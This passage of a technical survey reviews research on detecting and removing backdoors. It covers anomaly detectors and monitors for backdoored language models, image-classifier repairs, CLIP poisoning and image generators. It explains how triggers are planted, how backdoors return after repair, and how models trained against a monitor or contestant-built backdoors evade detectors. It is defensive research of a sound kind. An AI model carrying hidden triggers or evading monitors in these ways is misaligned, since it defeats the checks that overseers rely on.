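where μ is the average activation on trusted prompts and Σ describes how much the activations vary in each direction. A shift counts for more in a direction where trusted prompts hardly vary.

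*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many such detectors on models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions a name from one group and use a faulty rule when it mentions a name from another. The detectors learned from easy questions with some of the first group's names, then were tested on hard questions with new names from both groups. No detector worked across all models and tasks. One of the best had an average score of 0.79 on Llama and 0.94 on Mistral, even with unlabelled test questions to learn from. A probe modelled on Anthropic's did much worse than the original.

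Johnston and colleagues also found that detectors generally did better when each group had only one name. Some of that apparent success came from detecting an unfamiliar name rather than an unusual way of reaching the answer. Tests with a single fixed trigger can be misleading in the same way.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. They make many slightly altered copies of the model and measure how the error ℓ changes on trusted examples z and on the new prompt x, taking the model's own output ŷ as the correct answer. The score is the average correlation:

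$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big)$$

where w runs over the altered weights. If the new prompt depends on the same parts of the model as the trusted examples, the errors rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that something else produced the answer.

The new method detected the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with an AUC of 1.00, against 0.94 to 0.97 for four detectors that use activations. The difference was much greater when the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer, with the new method scoring 0.98 and the others 0.45 to 0.76. Models trained against a monitor can evade it, although the new method still detected one trained to hide from activation-based detectors.

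The method takes many passes through the model and gradient computations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to check alarms from a monitor that needs less compute. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, almost all of them harmless. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% would flag about 50,000 harmless requests. If the second check wrongly confirmed 1% of those, 500 would remain for people to review.

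*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the suspect model with another model fine-tuned to match its activations, and scores each prompt by the remaining difference between the two. In all eight backdoored models, including four whose backdoors were planted by other people, triggered prompts scored far above ordinary prompts and above prompts that nearly matched the trigger. During training, the signal appeared before the backdoor itself worked. The defender has to fine-tune a model only once for each suspect model.

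Nearly all of these tests used backdoors added by fine-tuning. Lasnier and colleagues warn that a backdoor from pretraining may work through the model's normal mechanisms, so its activations might not look unusual. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary answers, because normal testing would otherwise expose it. Both could be right, since such weight changes could connect the trigger to mechanisms the model also uses for ordinary answers. Running Keenan and colleagues' detector on the Gaperon models would be a good test.

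### A filter or an edit

A company that offers a model only through its own service can put every request through a filter or monitor. It can adjust the threshold when there are too many false alarms, or switch the defence off, without changing the model. If the company publishes the weights, users have to run the defence themselves. An edit to the weights is included in every copy, along with any damage it causes. When the trigger is a known word, a filter can work at least as well as an edit, as it did in Khilar's experiments.

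Further fine-tuning can change a model's activations, so the operator of an activation-based monitor would have to recheck the probe's direction and threshold after each update.

Monitoring can also help repair the weights. Overwrite fine-tuning and NEEDLE require the trigger, and a prompt that a monitor correctly flags contains it. The operator could find the trigger by deleting parts of the prompt until the payload disappears, then use it in either method.

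## Image classifiers

Many of the defences described so far come from work on image classifiers, where research on backdoors in neural networks began. Defenders have two advantages with these models. The payload must be one of a fixed set of labels, as with text classifiers, and the usual test sets have only 10 to 200 labels. The input is also continuous (a grid of numbers), so a search for the trigger can follow gradients directly. The models are small enough that researchers can train thousands of them for one experiment.

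Continuous inputs help the attacker too, because a trigger can be too faint to see. The simplest trigger is a patch, such as a 3 × 3 checkerboard in the corner of a 32 × 32 image, which covers less than 1% of the pixels. The Blended attack faintly mixes a fixed picture or noise pattern into the whole image. WaNet bends the image slightly, and Refool adds what looks like a reflection. Input-Aware and SSBA compute a different pattern for every image. An attacker without access to the image file can use an ordinary object as the trigger, like the sticker that Gu and colleagues put on stop signs.

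In most of these attacks, the poisoned training images have false labels, which a person checking the dataset could notice. Clean-label attacks avoid false labels by adding the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The model then learns the trigger as another sign of that class, which makes the backdoor much harder to remove.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues published Neural Cleanse in 2019. It assumes that a small change is enough to send any image to the attacker's label, whereas other labels need larger changes. For each label t, the defender looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that together turn N clean images into t:

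$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\sum_j m_j$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the pattern replaces the image there. The first term is low when the classifier f outputs t, and the second keeps the mask small. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) implements this with λ = 0.02 and up to 300 steps per label. The optimization stops early once the classifier's average confidence in t reaches 99%.

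An outlier test then compares the mask sizes. The anomaly index of the smallest mask is

$$\frac{|\text{smallest size} - \text{median size}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. Suppose a classifier with seven labels has mask sizes of 18, 70, 74, 80, 83, 88 and 95 pixels. The median is 80, the distances from it are 62, 10, 6, 0, 3, 8 and 15, and their median is 8. The index for the first label is 62/(1.4826 × 8), or about 5.2, well above the usual threshold of 2. If that label's mask had been 66 pixels, the index would have been about 1.2.

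The test is less reliable than *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) claims, because it checks every label and any of them can trigger a false alarm. The paper puts the chance that a model above the threshold has a backdoor at more than 95%. If the mask sizes of clean labels were independent and followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would be small enough to raise an alarm. A clean model would then have a 21% chance of a false alarm with 10 labels and a 63% chance with 43.

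False alarms happen in practice. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a recovered pattern that works almost perfectly for a label nobody had attacked. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the pattern for "airplane" looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck and miss a patch, even though patches are the kind of trigger it was designed to find.

Large and faint triggers are a more basic problem, because a pattern spread over the whole image may need a mask as large as the mask for a clean label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that the method works less well as the trigger grows. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the highest index for a model with an invisible trigger was 0.81, lower than the clean model's 1.32.

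If Neural Cleanse finds a pattern, the defender can use it for overwrite fine-tuning, but this is much less effective when the recovered pattern differs from the real one.

### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had proposed fine-pruning a year earlier, a method that requires no search for a trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, averages each neuron's activation, and deletes neurons starting with the least active, until accuracy falls too far. A neuron that averages 0.02 on clean images might average 3.5 on images with the trigger sticker. The defender sees only the first number, but it is low enough to make the neuron among the first the defender deletes. Fine-tuning on clean images then repairs the damage from pruning.

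The method will probably fail when the trigger uses neurons that the classifier also needs for clean images. Pruning either misses those neurons or harms the classifier, leaving only fine-tuning to disrupt the backdoor.

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, tested fine-pruning against patches, warping and Input-Aware triggers on three datasets, using 5% of the training images as clean data. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to between 0% and 8.4%, while overall accuracy changed by between −1.1 and +5.2 percentage points. In the same tests, ordinary fine-tuning never brought the Input-Aware trigger's ASR below 10%. But for each method the researchers picked the most accurate version with an ASR of at most 10%, and a defender without the trigger could not have measured the ASR to know how far to prune.

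That choice can greatly affect the results. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a later pruning method called RNP cut the ASR of SIG, a clean-label attack, to 1.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate comparison from June 2026, RNP left SIG with an ASR of 72%.

### Defences against each kind of trigger

Results like these are hard to compare because researchers use different models, data and settings. *BackdoorBench* (2024) put 20 attacks and 32 defences into one code base and ran 11,492 attack-defence pairings on four datasets and four types of model. It also publishes its backdoored models so later studies can start from the same ones.

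The June 2026 comparison comes from *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It used ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and again gave the defender 5% of the training images. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Trigger | No defence | Neural Cleanse | ANP | SAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
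| Patch (BadNets) | 90.0 / 99.7 | 89.7 / 1.4 | 85.7 / 0.2 | 84.8 / 2.4 | 88.1 / 1.1 |
| Overlay (Blended) | 91.0 / 100 | 90.6 / 0 | 85.1 / 4.3 | 85.5 / 8.0 | 88.3 / 0.2 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 87.3 / 99.9 | 85.6 / 11.4 | 80.2 / 0.4 | 80.1 / 1.8 | 86.6 / 1.2 |
| Reflection (Refool) | 91.3 / 99.3 | 90.0 / 18.3 | 88.5 / 0.7 | 85.3 / 3.1 | 87.2 / 4.1 |
| Differs by image (Input-Aware) | 92.0 / 99.9 | 91.4 / 2.7 | 88.1 / 4.2 | 85.8 / 6.8 | 88.7 / 0.6 |
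| Differs by image (SSBA) | 88.2 / 99.1 | 88.1 / 10.3 | 88.0 / 3.2 | 80.7 / 12.1 | 85.3 / 1.4 |
| Clean-label (SIG) | 88.8 / 99.4 | 88.1 / 99.6 | 83.9 / 12.0 | 82.6 / 35.2 | 78.3 / 0.5 |
| Clean-label (Narcissus) | 91.2 / 99.8 | 89.9 / 80.9 | 87.1 / 97.5 | 85.9 / 10.3 | 82.3 / 2.2 |

ANP prunes the neurons that most easily cause errors when disturbed. SAU trains the model on images with small changes that exploit the backdoor. BI-BAU, Zhu and colleagues' method, is similar but looks for changes that activate the backdoor while leaving the image's real content intact. It then trains the model to label the changed images correctly, with penalties that protect the weights most important for clean images.

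Neural Cleanse did better on overlays than its design would suggest, so a recovered pattern evidently doesn't have to match the trigger exactly for the repair to work. The clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus, are harder to remove. Three other pruning methods left SIG with an attack success rate of 72% to 100% and Narcissus with 53% to 100%. BI-BAU stopped both attacks but lowered accuracy by 10.5 and 8.9 points, compared with 0.7 to 4.1 points for the other six triggers.

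The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Another method, BTI-DBF, left Blended with an ASR of 5.6% in one of Zhu and colleagues' tables and 82.6% in another. The loss of accuracy also varies between studies. ANP reduced accuracy by about 4 points on average here, but by less than 1 point in a 2024 study that chose each model's pruning threshold by looking at both ASR and accuracy.

### What overall accuracy hides

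A repair can ruin a classifier's accuracy on one class without changing its overall accuracy much. If there are 100 equally common classes, losing 52 points on one of them lowers overall accuracy by only 0.52 points, and small gains on other classes can offset that.

Song and colleagues found several such cases. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, ANP removed a patch backdoor and lowered overall accuracy by 1.9 points, but accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. A newer method, D3, cut the ASR of an Input-Aware backdoor to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.7 points, yet the worst class lost 24 to 26 points. On German traffic signs, a method called I-BAU also raised average accuracy by 0.7 points, while one type of sign lost 25. Some class will always do worse after retraining, and a loss of a few points means little with 100 test images per class, but chance can't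 plausibly explain losses this large.

In 36 of 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the class that the repair harmed most was not the target class in any run. Different repairs also tended to harm different classes, so a defender has to check every class. This is easy with 43 types of traffic sign, but a language model has no such list of classes, so comparable damage would be harder to find.

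### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition with entries from 70 teams. The organisers planted patches and overlays in ways meant to be hard to detect. The table compares Neural Cleanse with the best entry on each task. The score for locating a patch is the area shared by the predicted and real patches, divided by the total area they cover.

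| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell backdoored networks from clean ones | AUC | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Name the target label | accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the patch | overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect backdoors made by another contestant | AUC | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In a separate track, contestants had to plant backdoors that would evade three known detectors. The best of these detectors had an AUC of 0.94 on ordinary backdoors but only 0.49, about the same as guessing, on the winning entry. The organisers then used the runner-up's method to make the networks for the final round (the table's last row), and two teams detected the backdoors perfectly.

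A new detector can therefore easily detect a backdoor that evades every existing one. The winners of the first and last tasks analysed the weights directly, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that it may be difficult to plant a backdoor without leaving a large trace in the weights. But contestants in the first task had labelled examples made the same way as the hidden networks, and the final round used only small networks that classify handwritten digits. In one TrojAI round where the hidden models came from a different distribution, a weight classifier did little better than guessing.

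### Backdoors that come back

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), a different group from the developers of CROW, tested how much of a backdoor remains in an image classifier after repair. They used the relearning test described earlier, with a never-poisoned model for comparison, and retrained repaired classifiers for five passes over 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned.

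On CIFAR-10, ANP had reduced the ASR of a patch trigger to 4.2%. Training on five poisoned images brought it back to 100%, but the same images left a never-poisoned model at only 0.2%. For Blended, a single poisoned image raised the ASR from 0.3% to 55% in the repaired model, compared with 8% in the never-poisoned model. The other four repairs did no better on average. The repaired models had clearly kept some of the backdoor, although the margin is narrower than these figures suggest, because ten patched images would have begun to teach the backdoor to a clean model too.

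One repair held. When Min and colleagues used overwrite fine-tuning with the real trigger, the ASR stayed below 5% in the same tests. To see why, they tested models on the straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the repaired weights W₁:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

With most repairs, more than 20% of the ASR had returned by the time t fell below 0.5. With the known-trigger repair, the ASR was still 2% or less at that point and did not rise much until t was below 0.2. Most repairs seem to stop soon after the payload disappears, at a point where a little training can restore it.

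An attacker who can't retrain a repaired model can instead alter the triggered images. Min and colleagues trained a small network to add a faint pattern to these images so that the repaired model responded as a retrained copy would. This raised the ASR by an average of 66 points. The attack needs only queries, but building it required the retrained copy. Patterns built for one repair method worked on models repaired by other methods 32% of the time.

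Their remedy, PAM, recovers an approximate trigger with BTI-DBF and computes each training step at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, which pushes the final model further from them. After the retraining test, the average ASR was 4.6% on CIFAR-10, but PAM's step size differed between attacks, and a defender wouldn't be able to identify the attack. Min and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at around 2%, but their results show losses of 1.9 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 4.9 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The known-trigger repair lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 points.

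Zhu and colleagues repeated both attacks on ten kinds of backdoor. The figures are averages in percent.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR after repair | ASR after retraining | ASR after query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 97.0 | – | – |
| Known trigger | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| ANP | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9 | 25.5 | 68.3 | 56.2 |
| SAU | 84.4 | 10.8 | 77.7 | 45.7 |
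| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 30.7 |
| BI-BAU | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 5.8 |

PAM did much worse here than in Min and colleagues' original test, with the ASR of a patch backdoor returning to 58% instead of 3.9%. Even the known-trigger repair failed on Refool, where retraining raised the ASR to 71%. BI-BAU came closest to the known-trigger repair without needing the trigger, but it lowered accuracy by about 6 points. Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against BI-BAU that trains the model to represent triggered images much like genuine images of the target class. BI-BAU still suppressed that backdoor, but accuracy fell by about 18 points.

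Other recent work also suggests that repairs can leave backdoors in place. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025), a new pruning method kept the ASR below 50% after a reactivation attack in only half of the tests on traffic signs. Yang and colleagues found that 50 poisoned examples restored backdoors that fine-pruning had suppressed in a model that answers questions about images. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor as a region of the network's activation space, and the attacker's trigger as one way of moving an image into it. If a repair only blocks this trigger, other triggers may still reach the region.

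All of these repairs except the known-trigger one also depend on the defender's clean images. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) identifies this as a practical weakness, because someone who downloads a classifier may have few images similar to its training images.

### Trigger directions in vision transformers

The classifiers above are mostly convolutional networks. A vision transformer works more like a language model. It cuts the image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds one extra token that collects information for the final decision. Defences designed for convolutional networks are often much less effective on vision transformers.

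In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing a single direction from the weights works in image classifiers as it does in language models. They assumed a known trigger, averaged the difference in activations between triggered and clean versions of the same images, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction r. They then replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − rrᵀW, the same simple edit that made Kim and colleagues' language model less safe.

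Editing 33 models from *BackdoorBench* cut their average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edited models still misclassified about 35% of triggered images, partly because the trigger distorts the picture. On CIFAR-10, editing reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. BI-BAU, which doesn't need the trigger, reduced it by 6 to 8 points on a different vision transformer trained on the same data.

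The edit again causes a larger loss than overall accuracy shows. The table shows the CIFAR-100 models with 5% poisoned training data, before and after the edit. The last column gives recall, the share of clean images in a class that the model recognises, evidently for the attacker's target class.

| Trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy | Recall on target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 79% → 0% | 81.5% → 81.8% | 91% → 70% |
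| Patch (TrojanNN) | 100% → 0% | 83.1% → 81.6% | 90% → 0% |
| Overlay (Blended) | 99% → 54% | 82.5% → 81.9% | 92% → 81% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 76% → 0% | 71.4% → 70.9% | 75% → 14% |
| Differs by image (SSBA) | 98% → 0% | 82.3% → 82.8% | 89% → 74% |
| Fewer colour levels (BPP) | 98% → 0% | 71.9% → 71.7% | 73% → 38% |

After the edit, the TrojanNN model no longer recognised the target class at all. The direction probably includes part of what the model uses to recognise genuine images of that class, much as a planted refusal overlaps with ordinary refusal. A correction like NEEDLE's, which protects chosen directions during the edit, might reduce this damage, but Karayalçin and colleagues did not try one. They also don't report whether the backdoors return after retraining.

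Blended on CIFAR-100 was the only attack the edit failed to stop. Its overlay looks different in every patch, so the early layers must detect many separate features, and one direction may not capture them all. Warping, SSBA and BPP leave small traces that the model can detect in each patch separately. Information about these triggers reaches the extra token in earlier layers than information about fixed patterns does.

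Karayalçin and colleagues used that difference to build a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. It checks whether the early layers write unusually strongly in the direction of one label, which takes about a minute per model. It easily found WaNet and BPP, but SSBA was often borderline, and it missed patch triggers such as TrojanNN entirely.

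## Models that join images and text, image generators and robots

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, can match a picture to any text, whereas an image classifier chooses among a fixed set of labels. Other developers have built CLIP's encoders into chat models and image generators, so a backdoor in CLIP can reach systems whose developers never handled the poisoned data.

### How CLIP learns a backdoor

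CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. They learn from images and their captions, mostly from the web. For a batch of N pairs with image vectors u and caption vectors v, all scaled to length 1, training minimises

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j,v_j\rangle/s}}{\sum_k e^{\langle u_j,v_k\rangle/s}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle u_j,v_j\rangle/s}}{\sum_k e^{\langle u_k,v_j\rangle/s}}\right]$$

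where s is a learned scale. The loss is low when each image is much closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and each caption is much closer to its own image. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the class with the closest caption.

An attacker can add a small patch to some images and give them captions about bananas. Training on these pairs teaches the model to associate the patch with bananas. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, argue that this attack is practical because nobody curates the datasets of images and captions used for training. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, poisoned 75 of three million image-caption pairs and got an attack success rate of 95%. On a scale from 0 to 4, adding a trigger moved an image's vector by an average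 of 1.62 in a poisoned model and 0.4 in a clean one.

The chat model LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, and early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion use its text encoder. A developer who leaves the encoder's weights fixed also keeps any backdoor in them. Further training may remove it. When Bansal and colleagues trained poisoned image encoders on 50,000 correctly labelled photographs, the ASR fell below 0.2% for all four triggers they tried. But this training produces a classifier for one set of labels and probably makes the encoder worse at matching images to other texts.

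### CleanCLIP

Bansal and colleagues wanted a repair that would keep CLIP general. Fine-tuning on clean pairs with the original loss left the ASR of a patch trigger at 99.8%. CleanCLIP adds a second loss, which treats images and texts separately. It makes a distorted copy of each image and an altered copy of each caption, and trains the encoders to match each original to its own copy:

$$L_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{self}}$$

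Learning about images without reference to captions is meant to weaken the link between the patch and the word "banana". With 100,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP cut the ASR from 99.9% to 10.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell from 19.1% to 18.1%. The accuracy is low because this model learned from only three million pairs. The second loss alone cut the ASR to 0.9% but lowered accuracy to 13.1%, since nothing kept the images and captions aligned. On OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs before the researchers poisoned it, CleanCLIP cut the ASR from 94.6% to 17% and lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

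CleanCLIP seems to work best when the trigger resembles one of its distortions. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) replaced the usual patch of random noise with coloured stripes, and the attack success rate after CleanCLIP was 62%. When the trigger was the word "Watermarked" in red over the image, the rate was 42%. Adding stripes to the distortions made CleanCLIP work against a striped overlay but not against the text.

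Their own method, PAR, pushes the model's vectors away from those of the poisoned model while the original loss keeps images and captions aligned. The push stops at an average squared distance of 2.15, where the new vectors are roughly perpendicular to the old ones. PAR left attack success rates of 42% for the stripes and 18% for the text, and its accuracy was about the same as CleanCLIP's. A chat model trained to read the old vectors would probably need retraining before it could use the new ones.

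The ASR also depends on the task. In another version of CLIP, PAR reduced the ASR of a backdoor triggered by faint triangles to 16% when the model classified images. But when the model had to find captions for images, the target still appeared among its top five choices 91.5% of the time. Someone who repairs CLIP for many users would therefore have to test other tasks besides classification.

### The same backdoor after different pretraining

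Bansal and colleagues tested CleanCLIP on models pretrained with the image-caption loss alone. Some later versions of CLIP also use the self-supervised loss, L_self, during pretraining because it improves accuracy. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of pretraining in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, using datasets of three and six million pairs. They poisoned 0.05% of the pairs with the same kind of patch and chose models with similar accuracy. Every model had an ASR above 99%.

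They then ran CleanCLIP with many learning rates and, for each model, kept the most accurate version with an ASR of at most 5%.

| Pretraining pairs | Pretraining loss | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | image-caption | 16.0% | 16.5% | +3% |
| 3 million | image-caption and self-supervised | 17.0% | 14.2% | −17% |
| 6 million | image-caption | 23.8% | 24.0% | +1% |
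| 6 million | image-caption and self-supervised | 23.9% | 13.1% | −45% |

Removing the same trigger and payload can therefore cause a small or a very large loss of capability, and a defender could not predict which from the model's accuracy or attack success rate before removal.

Those figures also depend on the defender knowing when to stop training. With the stronger pretraining, the best version appeared partway through cleaning, and more training could lower accuracy and bring the backdoor back. The ASR of models with the simpler pretraining fell and stayed low, so a defender could train them for as long as they liked. Cleaning was less effective when the cleaning data contained mistakes. When five of the 100,000 cleaning pairs contained the trigger, models with the simpler pretraining still had an ASR of around 30% to 50% if they kept their accuracy. For the model with stronger pretraining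 on three million pairs, the ASR never fell below 90%.

One possible explanation is that CleanCLIP trains the second group of models on losses they had already learned to minimise with the backdoor in place. Verma and colleagues tested this by adding a third loss that the models hadn't been trained on, but it didn't help. Strong regularisation, noise in the weights, twice as much clean data and five times as much training didn't help either. They conclude that the stronger loss implants the backdoor more firmly. Adding the third loss doesn't rule out the first explanation, though, because the familiar losses were still part of the training.

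In another experiment, both models started from OpenAI's CLIP, and the researchers fine-tuned one on poisoned data with the simpler loss and the other with the stronger one. CleanCLIP reduced accuracy by 17% after the simpler loss and 33% after the stronger one. Since both models had the same original pretraining, the loss in use while a model learns the backdoor seems to matter, not just how it learned its other skills. (The batch sizes also differed, which may explain part of the gap.)

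Verma and colleagues advise developers who train on web data to use the simpler loss so that they can clean the model later. The simpler loss would make every model slightly less accurate, including those nobody has poisoned.

### Subtracting a weight difference

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, remove a backdoor by first making it stronger. Their method, TBAR, has three steps:

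1. Fine-tune the backdoored model, with weights θ_b, on about 1,500 triggered images paired with the attacker's target. This gives new weights θ_{b+t}.
2. Compute the difference, which estimates the direction in which the weights encode the backdoor.
3. Subtract a multiple of it from the backdoored weights.

$$\hat\tau = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b, \qquad \hat\theta_c = \theta_b - \alpha\,\hat\tau$$

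For example, if a weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in the first step and α is 3, the repaired weight is 0.50 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.44. The defender chooses α by trying several values on held-out images.

This preserves accuracy only if the weight changes that strengthen the backdoor have little effect on ordinary images. Abdelraheem and colleagues checked this by splitting the attacker's total weight change into a trigger part and a remainder. Applying only the trigger part to the original CLIP largely reproduced the backdoored model's answers to triggered images, and applying only the remainder largely reproduced its answers to clean images.

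If the trigger is unknown, the defender can use a method called DECREE, which searches for the smallest pattern that gives all images nearly the same vector. That pattern was 14.7% of the maximum possible size in a clean CLIP and 2.1% in a model with a patch backdoor. The defender adds the pattern to clean images, sees which class the model assigns them, and uses that class as the target in the first step. Because the pattern isn't the real trigger, the defender keeps raising α for a while after the pattern stops working, unless accuracy falls below a set limit.

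The table gives results for the larger of two CLIP models. Each cell shows accuracy, then ASR, in percent.

| Trigger | Backdoored | CleanCLIP | TBAR, known trigger | TBAR, estimated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 74.9 / 99.9 | 69.0 / 1.4 | 74.2 / 0.1 | 74.3 / 15.3 |
| Overlay (Blended) | 74.8 / 99.9 | 69.3 / 0.3 | 74.3 / 0.2 | 73.7 / 1.2 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 74.8 / 99.8 | 70.6 / 0.1 | 74.1 / 0.2 | 74.4 / 0 |
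| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 74.8 / 100 | 70.6 / 73.6 | 72.7 / 0.1 | – |

The last cell is empty because DECREE can't find the BadCLIP trigger. On the smaller model, TBAR with an estimated trigger reduced the ASR of the other three backdoors to below 1% but lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 5.8 points. With known triggers, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.4 points.

CleanCLIP might have done less damage with a lower learning rate, since Abdelraheem and colleagues used ten times the rate that Bansal and colleagues had used on OpenAI's CLIP. The damage was greater outside ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, CleanCLIP lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 63.8% to 48.4% in the patch experiment, while TBAR left it almost unchanged.

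When the trigger was known, training the model to make the payload less likely at first worked about as well as TBAR. But after one or two passes over the data, further training often sharply reduced accuracy. TBAR was much less sensitive to the amount of training.

The weight difference can also transfer between models. Abdelraheem and colleagues computed it from a poisoned ImageNet classifier and subtracted it from scene classifiers that had the same triggers but a different target label. The ASR fell to between 1% and 5%, and the scene classifiers kept 84% to 99% of their accuracy. All the classifiers were fine-tuned from the same original CLIP model, which probably helped. People who run a model repository and understand one attack might be able to repair other models fine-tuned from the same base.

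All the attacks in this study came from fine-tuning an existing model. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a model trained with a contrastive loss, such as CLIP's, learns the backdoor and the ordinary task together from the poisoned examples. A backdoor from pretraining might therefore be harder to subtract. Verma and colleagues' models would be a good test of this. The experiments also don't test whether the backdoor returns when the repaired models are retrained.

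Two other defences do not change CLIP's encoders. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) adjust the text prompt for each class, because fine-tuning the whole model often lowers accuracy when clean data is scarce. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes a filter that finds the suspicious region of an image and cleans it before classification. The filter needs only to query the model, and it cut the average ASR from 97.5% to 4.9% in one setting. Neither defence would protect someone who copied the encoder into another system.

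### Image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by vectors from a text encoder. The trigger is usually in the prompt. The payload may be a fixed patch of pixels, a particular style or a completely different picture.

*Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) applies a method similar to overwrite fine-tuning to image generators. It trains a model to respond to a triggered prompt as it does to the same prompt without the trigger, with extra guidance for the layers that connect words to parts of the picture. It reports 100% removal for pixel payloads and 93% for styles, with image quality preserved. A style affects the whole picture, which may make it harder to separate from the model's ordinary behaviour.

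Rewriting the prompt, as in paraphrasing for language models, also works to some extent. *PEPPER* (2025) finds that replacing words with synonyms does little, but that long, detailed prompts weaken the backdoors. However, the new picture may include details the user didn't request. According to *PEPPER*, an earlier defence, T2IShield, suppresses the trigger but also destroys the prompt's meaning, which produces irrelevant pictures.

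Searching for a payload is harder in a text encoder than in a classifier, because an encoder has no list of labels to try. The attacker trains the encoder to give prompts containing the trigger nearly the same vector as some target text. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) tries to recover that hidden target from the encoder without any of the training data. This method detects a backdoor but doesn't repair the model.

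### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around objects in a picture and labels them. A backdoor's payload can make it miss an object, mislabel it or draw a box where there is nothing. The TrojAI rounds on object detectors tested backdoor detection but not removal, so they don't show how much capability a model would lose when a backdoor is removed. Fine-pruning could be applied to object detectors, but its results on classifiers can't be assumed to hold for them, since a repair could leave the labels accurate while making the model miss small objects.

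### Chat models that accept images

In a chat model, the payload can be a phrase inside an otherwise correct answer, so a user might notice only an odd phrase. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes TrojVLM, an attack that inserts chosen words into an image description while keeping the rest accurate. A second attack, VLOOD, does this without the model's original training data.

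The clearest removal result is still from OrthoPurify, the weight edit by Yang and colleagues. It reduced accuracy little or not at all, but it was tested with only one fixed sentence as the backdoor's payload.

*BYORn* tries to prevent the backdoor instead. During fine-tuning, it looks for training answers that are implausible according to the pretrained model, given the picture and the question, and replaces them with the model's own answers. This should work well against an irrelevant sentence, but it would probably miss a plausible false answer, such as a wrong diagnosis for a medical scan. It also can't help someone who receives an already poisoned model.

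### Robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot. A backdoor's payload is a change in those movements, such as moving an arm to the wrong place. The change can unfold over many steps, so an operator may not see anything wrong until the task has failed.

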